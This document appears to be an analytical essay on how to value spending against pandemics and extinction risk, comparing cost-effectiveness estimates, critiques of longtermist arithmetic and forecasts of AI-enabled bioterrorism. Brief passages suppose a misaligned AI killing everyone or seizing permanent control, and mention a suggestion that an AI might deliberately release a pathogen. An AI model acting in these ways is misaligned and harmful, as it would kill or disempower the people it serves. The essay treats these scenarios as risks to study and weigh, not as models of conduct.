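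Vasco Grilo, who has written widely on the cost-effectiveness of charity, estimated that epidemic and pandemic preparedness as a whole averts one disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to death or illness, for every $424 spent. He estimated that the top charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, avert one DALY for about $100, making them 4.21 times as cost-effective. He did not think this gap was large, given how uncertain his estimates were.

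Grilo's figure is equivalent to about $21,600 per life saved, assuming 51 DALYs per life. That is between 0.2% and 2% of the $1 million to $10 million at which rich countries usually value a life. The 51 is doubtful for a pandemic because it comes from the weight GiveWell gives to the death of a child, and COVID-19 mostly killed older people, who had fewer years left. The bigger limitation is that a single ratio for all of preparedness gives a funder little help in choosing between, say, a vaccine factory and a disease-monitoring network.

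### What a government would pay for its own citizens

Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, have argued that humanity should do much more to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley object to a prominent form of this argument on political grounds. They think that if all future generations count in full, even a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies extreme sacrifices by people now living, and a democratic government cannot make policy on that basis.

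They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for roads and pollution rules, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of their present citizens alone. As evidence, they cite the ten-year package described earlier, which would cost less than $400 billion and save American lives worth more than six times that before discounting.

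The weakest input is the assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, which nobody can check. But the package would still break even, before discounting, if the true cut were about 0.016 points. This margin is much narrower than the one behind the 2017 paper's ranking, though the calculation counts only people already alive in the United States. If each catastrophe killed 5 billion people worldwide, a cut of 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 5 million lives, at $80,000 each.

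Because the package also covers nuclear war and AI, the analysis supports more spending to reduce catastrophic risks in general but doesn't include a separate estimate for biosecurity.

### Pandemics on the historical scale

Economists who study ordinary pandemics have far better data than anyone who studies extinction. *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Bernstein, Ando and colleagues, 2022) looks at stopping outbreaks at their source by reducing spillover, the passage of a disease from animals to people. It considers three measures: watching for spillover and building global databases of viruses, managing the wildlife trade better, and greatly reducing deforestation.

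The measures would cost about $20 billion a year, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. To estimate the damage they might prevent, the researchers looked at every new viral disease that had spilled over from animals since 1918 and killed at least ten people, including the 1918 influenza, HIV, SARS and COVID-19. They estimated the value of the lives lost at at least $350 billion a year and direct economic losses at another $212 billion. They describe the cost as less than a twentieth of the value of the lives, though the rounded figures give about 6%.

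This result compares the cost of the measures with all the lives lost to these diseases, but the measures would prevent only some of those deaths. The lowest value of a life used in the study was about $107,000, so $350 billion represents about 3.3 million deaths in an average year. If the three measures prevented all of these deaths, each life saved would cost about $6,000. The figure would be $60,000 if they prevented a tenth of the deaths, and $600,000 if they prevented a hundredth. The programme would need to prevent only about 4% of the combined losses to pay for itself, but whether it would do so is the weakest part of the case.

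Starting the record in 1918 also raises the annual average, because the period then includes the deadliest influenza pandemic known. And the measures are specific to natural outbreaks, since preserving a forest does nothing to stop a pathogen made in a laboratory.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, assumed spillover would happen and estimated the value of having vaccine factories ready. A 2022 summary of their working paper, published under the same title by BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, lists the losses from COVID-19 as 7 million to 13 million excess deaths, nearly $14 trillion in lost output by 2024, and over $10 trillion in future wages because of disrupted schooling. Faster vaccination would have prevented some of these losses. Glennerster, Che and colleagues point out in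 *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that manufacturers have too little reason to build spare capacity themselves.

The economists based their estimate of how often future pandemics will occur on work by Marani and colleagues, who had collected data on epidemics since 1600. In slides for a talk, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) explain that large pandemics are too rare to count over a short period, but that over a longer one the causes of death change, for example when antibiotics arrive. Marani and colleagues found a stable relationship between the numbers of smaller and larger epidemics, so the number of large ones can be estimated from the number of small ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power law in a similar way, but extended it far beyond any attack on record.

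Glennerster and colleagues put the expected losses from all future pandemics at nearly $18 trillion in present value, or over $700 billion a year. Their 2022 slides gave $800 billion a year. They then assessed a programme that would spend $60 billion at the start on factories and supplies, and $5 billion a year afterwards, so that vaccines for 70% of the world's population could be produced within six months of a new virus appearing. The programme would have a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with investing only once a pandemic arrives. If the United States did it alone, the net gain would be over $60 billion.

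The same figures give a rough estimate of R for this programme. At a discount rate of about 4%, losses of $700 billion a year are worth $18 trillion today, and spending $5 billion a year for ever is worth $125 billion. The programme therefore costs about $185 billion in total. Its benefit before costs is about $685 billion, or around 4% of the expected losses. The share is small partly because the world would develop vaccines anyway, but more slowly, so only the time saved counts as a benefit. The World Bank figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for ordinary outbreaks was 20%, for a broader programme at a similar cost.

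The programme's spare factories save lives only if researchers can also quickly find a vaccine that works, as they did for COVID-19. No study of past epidemics can establish that researchers will find one quickly for a pathogen designed to resist vaccines.

### Halving every risk at once

In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), three economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan estimated how much humanity would gain if every extinction risk that people wholly or partly cause, including nuclear war, AI and engineered pathogens, were halved from 2026 to 2125. They allowed for up to 1.6 million more years of human history, the same figure that Matheny and the 2017 paper used, and gave future people the same weight as present ones.

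The gain is still only 35 to 49 years of human survival. For a population of 8.4 billion, that is 296 to 412 billion life-years, about the combined remaining life expectancy of everyone now alive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's L was over 20,000 times larger.

The result is so modest because, in this model, the risk returns to its full level in 2126 and stays there. If the risk is 0.1% a year, humanity survives for about 1,000 years on average. Halving the risk for a century lowers the chance of extinction in that century by about 5 percentage points, which adds about 50 years (5% of 1,000). If the risk is 0.01% a year, humanity survives for about 10,000 years on average, but halving the risk lowers the chance of extinction that century by only about half a percentage point, so the gain is again about 50 years. A smaller risk leaves a longer future to protect but less risk to remove, and the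 two effects nearly cancel. The economists also found that shortening the horizon from 1.6 million years to 10,000 made little difference to the gain.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* is less reliable in its dollar figures. The economists value a life-year at world output per person, $13,138, but they give two different totals, $1,315 trillion to $1,831 trillion and $3,582 trillion to $4,988 trillion. Neither matches the stated inputs, which give roughly $3,900 trillion to $5,400 trillion. The lower range implies a world economy of about $37 trillion, a third of its present size, so it probably rests on an old figure for world output. The model also gives nonsensical results under discounting. At any discount rate above 0.0001% a year, it can assign a negative benefit to halving the risk of extinction, which the economists attribute partly to their assumption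 that humanity dies out within 1.6 million years.

The annual risks behind the range of 35 to 49 years come from published opinions, including an even chance of extinction this century that the economists attribute to the astronomer Martin Rees. For a funder, the weakest point is the assumption that all these risks could be halved. Nobody has proposed a programme that would do this, and the study estimates only the value of halving the risks, without the cost.

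### Why the figures differ

| Estimate | Whose lives count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, in the 80,000 Hours interview | Humanity as a whole | The months or year by which new technology arrives early | $20 billion per basis point; $25,000 per life if only present people count |
| Lewis | People alive in 2018 | One year of spending | $1,500–$26,000 per life-year |
| Grilo | People alive now or soon | Near term | $424 per DALY |
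| Shulman and Thornley | Americans | Ten years | About $2.2 million per life |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Everyone exposed to new animal viruses | An average year, judged from 1918 onwards | $20 billion a year, against at least $350 billion in lives lost |
| Glennerster and colleagues | Everyone, with lost output and schooling added | All future pandemics, discounted | Net gain of over $500 billion |
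| *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* | Present and future people equally | Risk halved for 100 years, effects followed for 1.6 million | 296–412 billion life-years, with no cost given |

Only the last of these estimates explicitly counts the lives of future generations, so disagreement about the value of those lives cannot explain most of the spread. Much of the spread comes from how many present people each researcher expects to die without the programme. Bernstein and colleagues' figures imply 3.3 million deaths a year from ordinary spillover. The Oxford survey's 2% chance of extinction in an engineered pandemic implies about 1.6 million a year, averaged over the century. Lewis's 1% for all causes implies 760,000. The power-law estimate for terrorism implies 11,000, about 300 times fewer than ordinary spillover. Someone who accepts the power law and counts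 only present people should therefore be far more concerned about another pandemic like COVID-19 than about extinction.

The share of the risk that spending can remove is at least as uncertain. Researchers have some basis for estimating it when they know how a measure works. For example, they can estimate how much time spare vaccine capacity would save. They have no such basis for the risk of extinction, which is why two guesses in the discussion of Lewis's essay differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

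Estimates also differ in whose lives they count and how much they value each one. Shulman and Thornley's package costs nearly 28 times as much per life saved when only Americans are counted as when everyone is. Studies that report benefits in dollars must also put a value on a life, and the American government's figure of $14.2 million is more than 130 times the lowest that Bernstein and colleagues used. Switching from the lower value to the higher one would make a marginal programme look excellent, even though it would save the same number of people.

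Even estimates that agree closely may do so by coincidence. If each person saved has 40 to 50 years left to live, Open Philanthropy's floor is $500 to $625 per life-year, close to Grilo's $424 per DALY. But Open Philanthropy's figure is for research that brings forward protection against existential catastrophe, and Grilo's is for epidemic preparedness in general. If the risk of extinction were a hundred times lower than Cotra assumed, Open Philanthropy's figure would rise to between $50,000 and $62,500 per life-year, but ordinary epidemics would still kill as many people each year.

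## How much depends on counting future generations?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie set L at 10^16 life-years, which is 25,000 times what the 8 billion people now alive have left to live. Anyone who gives no weight to future people can reject the 2017 estimate for that reason alone. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad gives future people full weight and still concludes that L is far too large, because preventing extinction this century does not guarantee that humanity survives later centuries.

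### Background risk

An L of 10^16 is based on humanity lasting another million years, or 10,000 centuries. The programme in the 2017 paper lasts only one century, but the paper credits it with all 10,000, as if nothing else could end humanity once it had escaped a pandemic in this century. Thorstad objects that this ignores background risk, the existential risk that remains from all other causes, now and in later centuries. Better health systems would do little to prevent a nuclear war, and if nobody maintained them, they would not stop a pandemic in the 23rd century either.

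Suppose that humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century. If it gets through this one, it has a 90% chance of getting through the next, an 81% chance of getting through the next two, and so on. The number of centuries it can then expect, including this one, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1 / 0.1 = 10.

Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century, so L is 10^13 instead of 10^16, and every extinction figure in the 2017 table rises a thousandfold. For any constant risk r per century, L is 10^12 / r, which gives these costs per life-year:

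| | 2017 paper | 1% risk per century | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, life-years | 10^16 | 10^14 | 10^13 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Model 1 (survey) | $0.125–$5 | $25–$500 | $125–$5,000 | $250–$10,000 |
| Model 2 (laboratories) | $31–$1,600 | $3,100–$160,000 | $31,000–$1.6 million | $63,000–$3.1 million |
| Model 3 (power law) | $18–$50 | $1,800–$5,000 | $18,000–$50,000 | $36,000–$100,000 |

Thorstad published figures for 1% and 20%. His survey figures are lower than these, mainly because he took the survey's lowest estimate to be 0.5%, where the 2017 paper has 0.05%. (If the total risk is 1%, pandemics cannot account for 2%, so the 1% column limits N to 1%.)

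He compares the results with about $100 per life-year, which he derives from GiveWell's estimate that the best global health charities save a life for around $5,000. At a 10% risk per century, even the survey's most favourable figure is slightly more expensive than that. Preventing extinction still looks reasonable by the $100,000 standard that rich countries apply to healthcare, except in the less favourable half of the laboratory model's range. The correction is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that biosecurity is more cost-effective than the best charities than to the claim that governments should pay for it. It also weakens the 2017 paper's ranking of preventing extinction above preventing smaller attacks, because the laboratory model's range now overlaps with the $250,000 to $2.5 million for attacks that kill tens of thousands.

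Thorstad also works out a more generous version, in which the programme cuts pandemic risk by 1% in every future century. At a total risk of 20%, the costs are a fifth of those in the table, and at 1% they almost exactly match the 2017 figures. The single-century version is fairer, because the $250 billion pays for only one century of health systems and nobody has estimated the cost of 10,000 centuries of them.

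### Per-century and cumulative risk

Behind the objection is a distinction between the risk in each century and the cumulative risk, which is the chance that extinction happens at some point over a longer period. If the risk per century is a constant r, then over n centuries

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^n.

At 10% per century, the cumulative risk is 65% over ten centuries and more than 99.99% over a hundred.

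Thorstad's example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct if the cut is to cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century has to stay below about 2 in a million for ten million centuries. Many longtermists put the risk in this century alone at 15% to 20%. On those figures, to achieve Bostrom's tiny reduction, people would have to cut the risk per century by a factor of roughly 100,000, and their descendants would have to keep it that low.

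This objection is strong if the risk would otherwise stay high in later centuries. But if later centuries will be safe anyway, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point raises the chance of a very long future by nearly the same amount, and Bostrom's arithmetic holds.

If the risk stays constant from century to century, a higher level of risk makes a given reduction less valuable, as Thorstad shows in a companion paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023). Removing all of this century's risk is worth one extra century of human life, or 10^12 life-years. Halving it is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because of the same cancellation that limited the gain to 35 to 49 years in the study of halving every risk at once. A reduction of one basis point is therefore worth 10 billion life-years if the total risk is 1% per century, but 500 million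 if it is 20%.

Thorstad tests whether growth could restore the enormous estimates. If each century's value grows in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. The same proportional cut in a 0.2% risk is worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century. Growth can therefore greatly raise the estimated value of reducing risk, but mostly for people who already think the risk is low.

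A constant risk works much like a discount rate, here about 0.1% a year for a risk of 10% per century. It gives the distant future little weight because people are unlikely to survive that long, without treating their lives as less important. With L at 10^13, counting future generations makes preventing extinction 25 times as valuable as counting only people now alive, instead of 25,000 times. The three models of pandemic risk in the 2017 paper differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so for someone who expects a constant 10% risk per century, cost-effectiveness depends much more on the probability of an extinction-level pandemic than on whether future generations count.

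### A time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils" after they learn how to destroy themselves and before they learn to control that power. If humanity is in such a period and survives it, the risk could fall to almost nothing. People might settle around several stars, so that no single disaster could reach them all, or advanced AI might become capable enough to prevent disasters.

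Vasco Grilo supposed that existential risk is 10% a century for three centuries and roughly zero after that, which makes the total chance of a catastrophe 27.1%. A programme that lowers this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points lowers the total by 0.0081 points, so 81% of the benefit lasts. Taking 81% of the 2017 paper's 10^16 life-years gives an L of 8.1 × 10^15, which barely changes the original costs.

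The period of high risk has to be short, however, and the risk afterwards close to zero. If a risk of 10% per century lasts for 20 centuries instead of three, surviving this century gives humanity only a 14% chance of reaching safety. If it lasts for 50, the chance is 0.6%. If the risk falls after three centuries to 1% per century instead of zero, L is about 8 × 10^13, still only 1/120 of the 2017 figure. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. It requires risk to fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low for most of the rest of history, and the evidence that people have dangerous new technologies doesn't suggest that they will learn to control them.

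*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay from 2025, argues that preventing a catastrophe can have enormous value even if the hypothesis is unlikely. If there is a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping a given catastrophe, the value of preventing that catastrophe falls only a hundredfold. For the 2017 paper, this would mean an L of about 10^14, the same as for a constant risk of 1% per century. The essay treats a hundredfold cut as trivial because it starts from a future of 10^52 people, far more than the Earth could support.

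Grilo took the argument much further by assuming 10^28 future lives. He put the pandemic risk this century at 1% and assumed that $250 billion would cut it by one basis point, to 0.99%. That would save 10^24 lives in expectation, or 4 trillion per dollar. If the time of perils had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, the programme would still save four lives per dollar, over 10,000 times as many as GiveWell's top charities. Grilo thought one in a trillion was too low, but he was also very unsure of the pandemic risk. If that risk is one in a million instead of 1%, and the chance of a time of perils is still one in a trillion, biosecurity and those charities are about equally cost-effective.

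His result depends more on the 10^28 lives than on the time of perils. With the 2017 paper's future of 10^16 life-years, a one-in-a-trillion chance of safety adds about 8,000 life-years to an L of 10^13, a negligible amount. The chance would have to be about 1 in 800 to double L. A funder who won't count people on other planets therefore has to think the hypothesis has at least a modest chance of being true for it to affect the estimate much.

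Some people also object to letting such small probabilities decide anything. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from one in 10^20, yet the choice between them changes the answer by a factor of 100 million. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a minute chance of an enormous gain outweigh every ordinary benefit, and some philosophers reject expected-value reasoning in those cases. *Contra Thorstad* even claims that the future has infinite expected value, because there is some chance of creating infinitely many happy minds. A reader replied that the same chance exists whatever one does, so every option has infinite expected value and the calculation cannot rank them.

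Another reader argued that in ordinary life larger promised rewards are usually less likely, and that astronomical ones should be no exception. The essay answers that the probability would have to shrink at least as fast as the reward grows, and that any doubt that it does restores the enormous expected value. The arithmetic is valid, but it makes the conclusion depend on whichever scenario has the largest payoff and the least evidence, which is a poor basis for comparing two budgets.

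Grilo later changed his mind. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024), he argues that preventing extinction soon clearly makes the worst futures less likely, but need not make the best ones more likely. If a pen goes missing from his desk for ten minutes, it is probably still in the house and almost certainly not on Mars. Similarly, he expects a programme that averts extinction to lead mostly to futures slightly better than extinction, and to have practically no effect on the chance of far better ones.

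This goes too far in the other direction. If respirators stopped a pandemic that would have killed everyone, the survivors would have roughly the same prospects as people had before it, and Grilo gives no reason why those prospects should exclude a long future. More plausibly, a world that comes close to extinction may be badly governed or unusually violent, and so more likely than average to suffer another disaster. Thorstad makes the related point that N and L in the formula are not independent. Riskier futures contain fewer people, so estimating the two separately overstates their product.

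### Smaller catastrophes and future population

Thorstad's third objection to L is that it assumes a steady population of 10 billion. The world's fertility rate has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then decline. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. At 100 years each, they would live 2 to 3 trillion life-years, which is less than L at a constant 10% risk, even with no risk of extinction. Fertility could recover, for example because groups with large families come to make up most of the population, but fertility is falling in those groups too, and nobody can forecast birth rates for thousands of years.

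If birth rates matter this much, other ways of changing the future population might compete with preventing extinction on cost-effectiveness. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, start from the familiar argument that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, because survivors of the catastrophe could rebuild. They point out that this assumes the population would recover, and that standard population models often predict it would not.

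They measure the difference with what they call the long-term value ratio:

share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost.

The share of future lives lost divided by the share of present lives lost is 1 for extinction, which destroys 100% of both. If a pandemic kills 10% of people and the population soon returns to its old path, the ratio is close to zero. If every later generation is also 10% smaller, the ratio is 1. Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care about present people and already divide their spending so that an extra dollar would save the same number of them whichever catastrophe it went towards. Under that assumption, a donor who values all generations equally does the most good by funding work against the catastrophe with the highest ratio.

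In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, survivors have more land each and can afford more children, so the population recovers. Preventing extinction is therefore more valuable than preventing smaller disasters. Economists generally think this model fits modern societies badly, since births have fallen as incomes have risen. It could become relevant again if machine labour and capital grew until energy or land limited them. If social norms determine family size instead, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A population that falls by half then stays at half of what it would have been, and the ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.

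The third model, Barro–Becker, includes two opposing effects. After a disaster, workers are scarce and wages rise, so people can afford more children but also lose more income by taking time off to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than 13%, but a larger loss grows over time. The ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35% of people. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into these numbers because they depend on uncertain settings. The model was also built for ordinary family decisions, so there is little reason to trust it after a third of humanity has died.

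A pandemic kills people and leaves buildings and machines intact, which Alexandrie calls a pure population shock. War destroys both. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half of all capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before, and wages would be unchanged. Both economic and social models then predict that people would have the same number of children, so the population would stay permanently halved. (The Malthusian model agrees only if the war destroys natural resources in the same proportion.)

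The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Distributing bed nets to protect against malaria saves a life for about $5,000. Alexandrie and Eden add $40,000 of new capital for each person saved, so that nobody else becomes poorer and has fewer children. In the Barro–Becker model, this permanently raises the population by one part in 8 billion. They calculate that $100 spent this way adds 275 billion future lives in expectation, over 1,000 times as many as the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had estimated for biosecurity.

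That advantage depends heavily on the biosecurity estimate Alexandrie and Eden chose for comparison. Raising all future population by 1 part in 10,000 is worth as much as removing one basis point of extinction risk. That means adding 800,000 people now, which costs $36 billion at $45,000 per person. The biosecurity estimate they used implies roughly $50 trillion per basis point, but the 2017 paper's most favourable estimate works out at $125 billion, and Ajeya Cotra's floor for Open Philanthropy was $20 billion. Against Cotra's figure, bed nets with capital are somewhat less cost-effective than preventing extinction. The comparison also assumes that the Barro–Becker model holds for as long as humanity lasts. Alexandrie and Eden present the programme as an illustration and do not recommend it.

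The weakest step in Alexandrie and Eden's general argument is the assumption that governments already balance their spending across catastrophes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suspected that governments neglect the most extreme ones. If so, the first few effective measures against extinction could be unusually cheap, and preventing extinction could still be the best use of money even if smaller disasters had the same ratio. Spending on pandemics is also hard to divide by severity, since a stockpile of respirators protects against both mild and catastrophic outbreaks. Still, Alexandrie and Eden show that preventing extinction is not automatically a far higher priority than preventing smaller disasters, even for someone who counts every future life.

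### Comparing two ways of preventing extinction

Most of these disputes stop mattering when the choice is between two programmes that both reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose, as an invented example, that $10 billion spent on one programme lowers this century's risk by one basis point, and the same sum spent on another lowers it by two:

| Life-years lost in an extinction | First programme, per life-year | Second programme, per life-year |
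|---|---|---|
| 400 billion (people now alive) | $250 | $125 |
| 10^13 (constant 10% risk per century) | $10 | $5 |
| 10^16 (the 2017 paper) | 1 cent | half a cent |

The second programme is twice as good in every row, because both programmes protect the same L. Two funders can therefore agree on where the money should go even if they disagree about whether future people count, how long humanity will last or how many children people will have.

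L cancels only if both programmes prevent the same loss at the same time. A discount rate favours the programme whose risk comes sooner. At 5% a year, a life-year 50 years from now counts for 9% of one today. If a funder expects one danger in the 2030s and the other in the 2080s, the programme against the later one would need to be more than ten times as effective to be worth as much.

Each programme also leaves the other risk unchanged. If a misaligned AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century and an unrelated pandemic has a 2% chance, someone saved from the pandemic could still be killed by the AI. Reducing the pandemic risk by one basis point is then worth about 8% less than reducing the AI risk by one basis point. This difference is small, but it grows to nearly half if the AI risk is 50%.

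How long the benefit lasts can matter much more. In Thorstad's model, when the total risk is 10% per century, a small permanent cut in risk is worth ten times as much as the same cut for one century. When the total risk is 1%, it is worth a hundred times as much. Arvo Muñoz Morán, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model so that both the risk and the duration of the benefit can vary. Respirators wear out, but a lasting solution to alignment might protect every later century. If safe AI also ended the time of perils by reducing other risks, alignment research would protect a larger L than biosecurity does. The dispute over the time of perils would then affect the comparison directly, but only to the extent that the research caused that safety rather than just helping humanity survive until it arrived.

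The long-term future could also depend on whether a pathogen or a misaligned AI caused the catastrophe. Grilo guesses that another intelligent species would very probably evolve if humans died out. A pathogen that killed only humans would leave room for that, but a misaligned AI might prevent it. Grilo also guesses that an AI that replaced humanity could be a worthy successor. If an AI took permanent control without killing anyone, a funder who counts only life-years among people now living would record almost no loss.

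Biosecurity has benefits besides preventing extinction, and their relative importance depends on L. Suppose that a programme reduces extinction risk by one basis point and also saves 2 million people from dying in ordinary pandemics, gaining 50 life-years for each. For a funder who counts only people now alive, saving people from ordinary pandemics makes up 71% of the benefit. At an L of 10^13 it makes up 9%, and at 10^16 only 0.01%. This benefit is therefore a reason to favour biosecurity over alignment research for a funder who gives little weight to the future, but a negligible one for a funder who accepts the 2017 paper's L.

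## How far has AI raised the risk of an engineered pandemic caused by people?

Forecasters think AI able to teach beginners to work with viruses would make a large human-caused outbreak roughly two to seven times as likely. They disagree far more about how big the risk was to begin with. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, one group's median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen ends humanity this century was 100 times another group's. Most of the forecasts about AI are for outbreaks that kill at least 100,000 people, whereas N in the 2017 formula is the chance that everyone dies.

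### Estimates that did not single out AI

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-run questions, and 80 were experts, including 14 in biological risk. They made forecasts and worked in teams, where they tried to persuade each other. The organisers asked about extinction by disease only in private surveys before and after the tournament, and did not ask for written reasons, because discussing how a pathogen might kill everyone could itself be dangerous.

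Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity this century at 0.8%, and the chance that one causes extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, at 0.01%. The median biorisk expert gave 3% and 1%. The groups differed much more on whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction than on whether it would happen. Dividing one median by the other is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the experts expected about one in three such catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters about one in 80. The three models in the 2017 paper also differ most on the step from catastrophe to extinction.

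Neither group is an obvious authority. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. Eight of the original 14 experts were graduate students, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, whose members are likely to think the risk is high. The superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting questions that resolve within months or a few years.

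The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters were, but their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, compared with the superforecasters' 0.19 or so. The experts may have expected the danger to come after 2050, or from a source that the questions left out. Williams suggests that one such source is an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen.

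*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts argued for four months without materially changing each other's views. Their estimates of extinction risk from engineered pathogens moved further apart during the tournament, as the superforecasters' estimate fell by a factor of ten and the experts' rose slightly.

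The philosopher Toby Ord gave a higher figure than either group. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a century at 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. Some of the difference is due to definitions, because his figure covers a longer period than the tournament's and includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. Ord based the figure on his judgement rather than a model, drawing on the history of laboratory escapes and state weapons programmes, and on how quickly biotechnology was getting cheaper.

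Thorstad, who objects to estimates of L, thinks that N is exaggerated too. He explains his doubts about high estimates of existential risk in the podcast interview *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk* and on his blog. He places the burden of proof on those who give high estimates, and evidence like Ord's does not meet it. Laboratory escapes and weapons programmes show that people could cause a terrible pandemic, but they provide little evidence about whether a pandemic could kill everyone.

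Many forecasters in the tournament also argued that hardly anyone would want such a weapon, because nobody can aim a contagious disease and attackers have easier ways to kill. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, and that a few groups might want to kill everybody.

Thorstad's objection is a good reason to distrust a figure like 3.3%, but it does not show that the superforecasters' 0.01% is right. Someone who gave the superforecasters a 90% chance of being right and the experts 10% would get an average of 0.109%, about eleven times the superforecasters' figure. The experts' estimate therefore accounts for most of the average unless one is very confident that it is wrong.

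The table puts these forecasts into the 2017 formula, with C at $250 billion and R at 1%. It includes a 2021 forecast that Williams lists for comparison, from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The last column counts only the 400 billion life-years that people now alive have left.

| Forecast | Outcome | N | Cost per life-year, L = 10^16 | Cost per life-year, people now alive |
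|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 3.3% | 8 cents | $1,900 |
| Tournament, biorisk experts | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 | 1% | 25 cents | $6,300 |
| Metaculus | Population falls by over 95% by 2100 | 0.17% | $1.50 | $37,000 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 | 0.01% | $25 | $630,000 |

If we count future generations, using the 2017 paper's value for L, the programme looks cheap in every row of the table. If we count only people alive now, it costs well under the $100,000 standard for healthcare in rich countries by the experts' forecasts, but six times that standard by the superforecasters' forecasts.

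### What forecasters expect AI to change

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that the effect of AI is harder to estimate in biology than in computer security, where experts can consult decades of records of past attacks. It concludes that estimates of biological risk have to rely more on experts' reasoning about attacks that have never happened.

The largest survey of this kind appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. It then asked how their forecasts would change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026. If AI matched the best of five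 teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to do this well until after 2030. In fact, OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it the test in April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken at face value, implied a risk of 1.5% a year, five times their baseline.

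Later forecasts do not show this fivefold increase. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The survey began after o3 had passed the test that was supposed to bring about the increase. The median was again 0.3%, although the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths. The respondents were not the same 68 people as before, so the result does not show whether anyone changed their mind. The earlier group may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would be far more useful in a real laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

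The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a difference of at least 200-fold.

A model can show more clearly where an increase would come from. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered only individuals and very small groups. His model multiplies the number of people who could make a dangerous virus by the share who would try, the share whom the authorities would fail to stop, and the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic. He estimated the current risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. If AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, he estimated that the risk would rise to 1.0% a year, nearly seven times as high.

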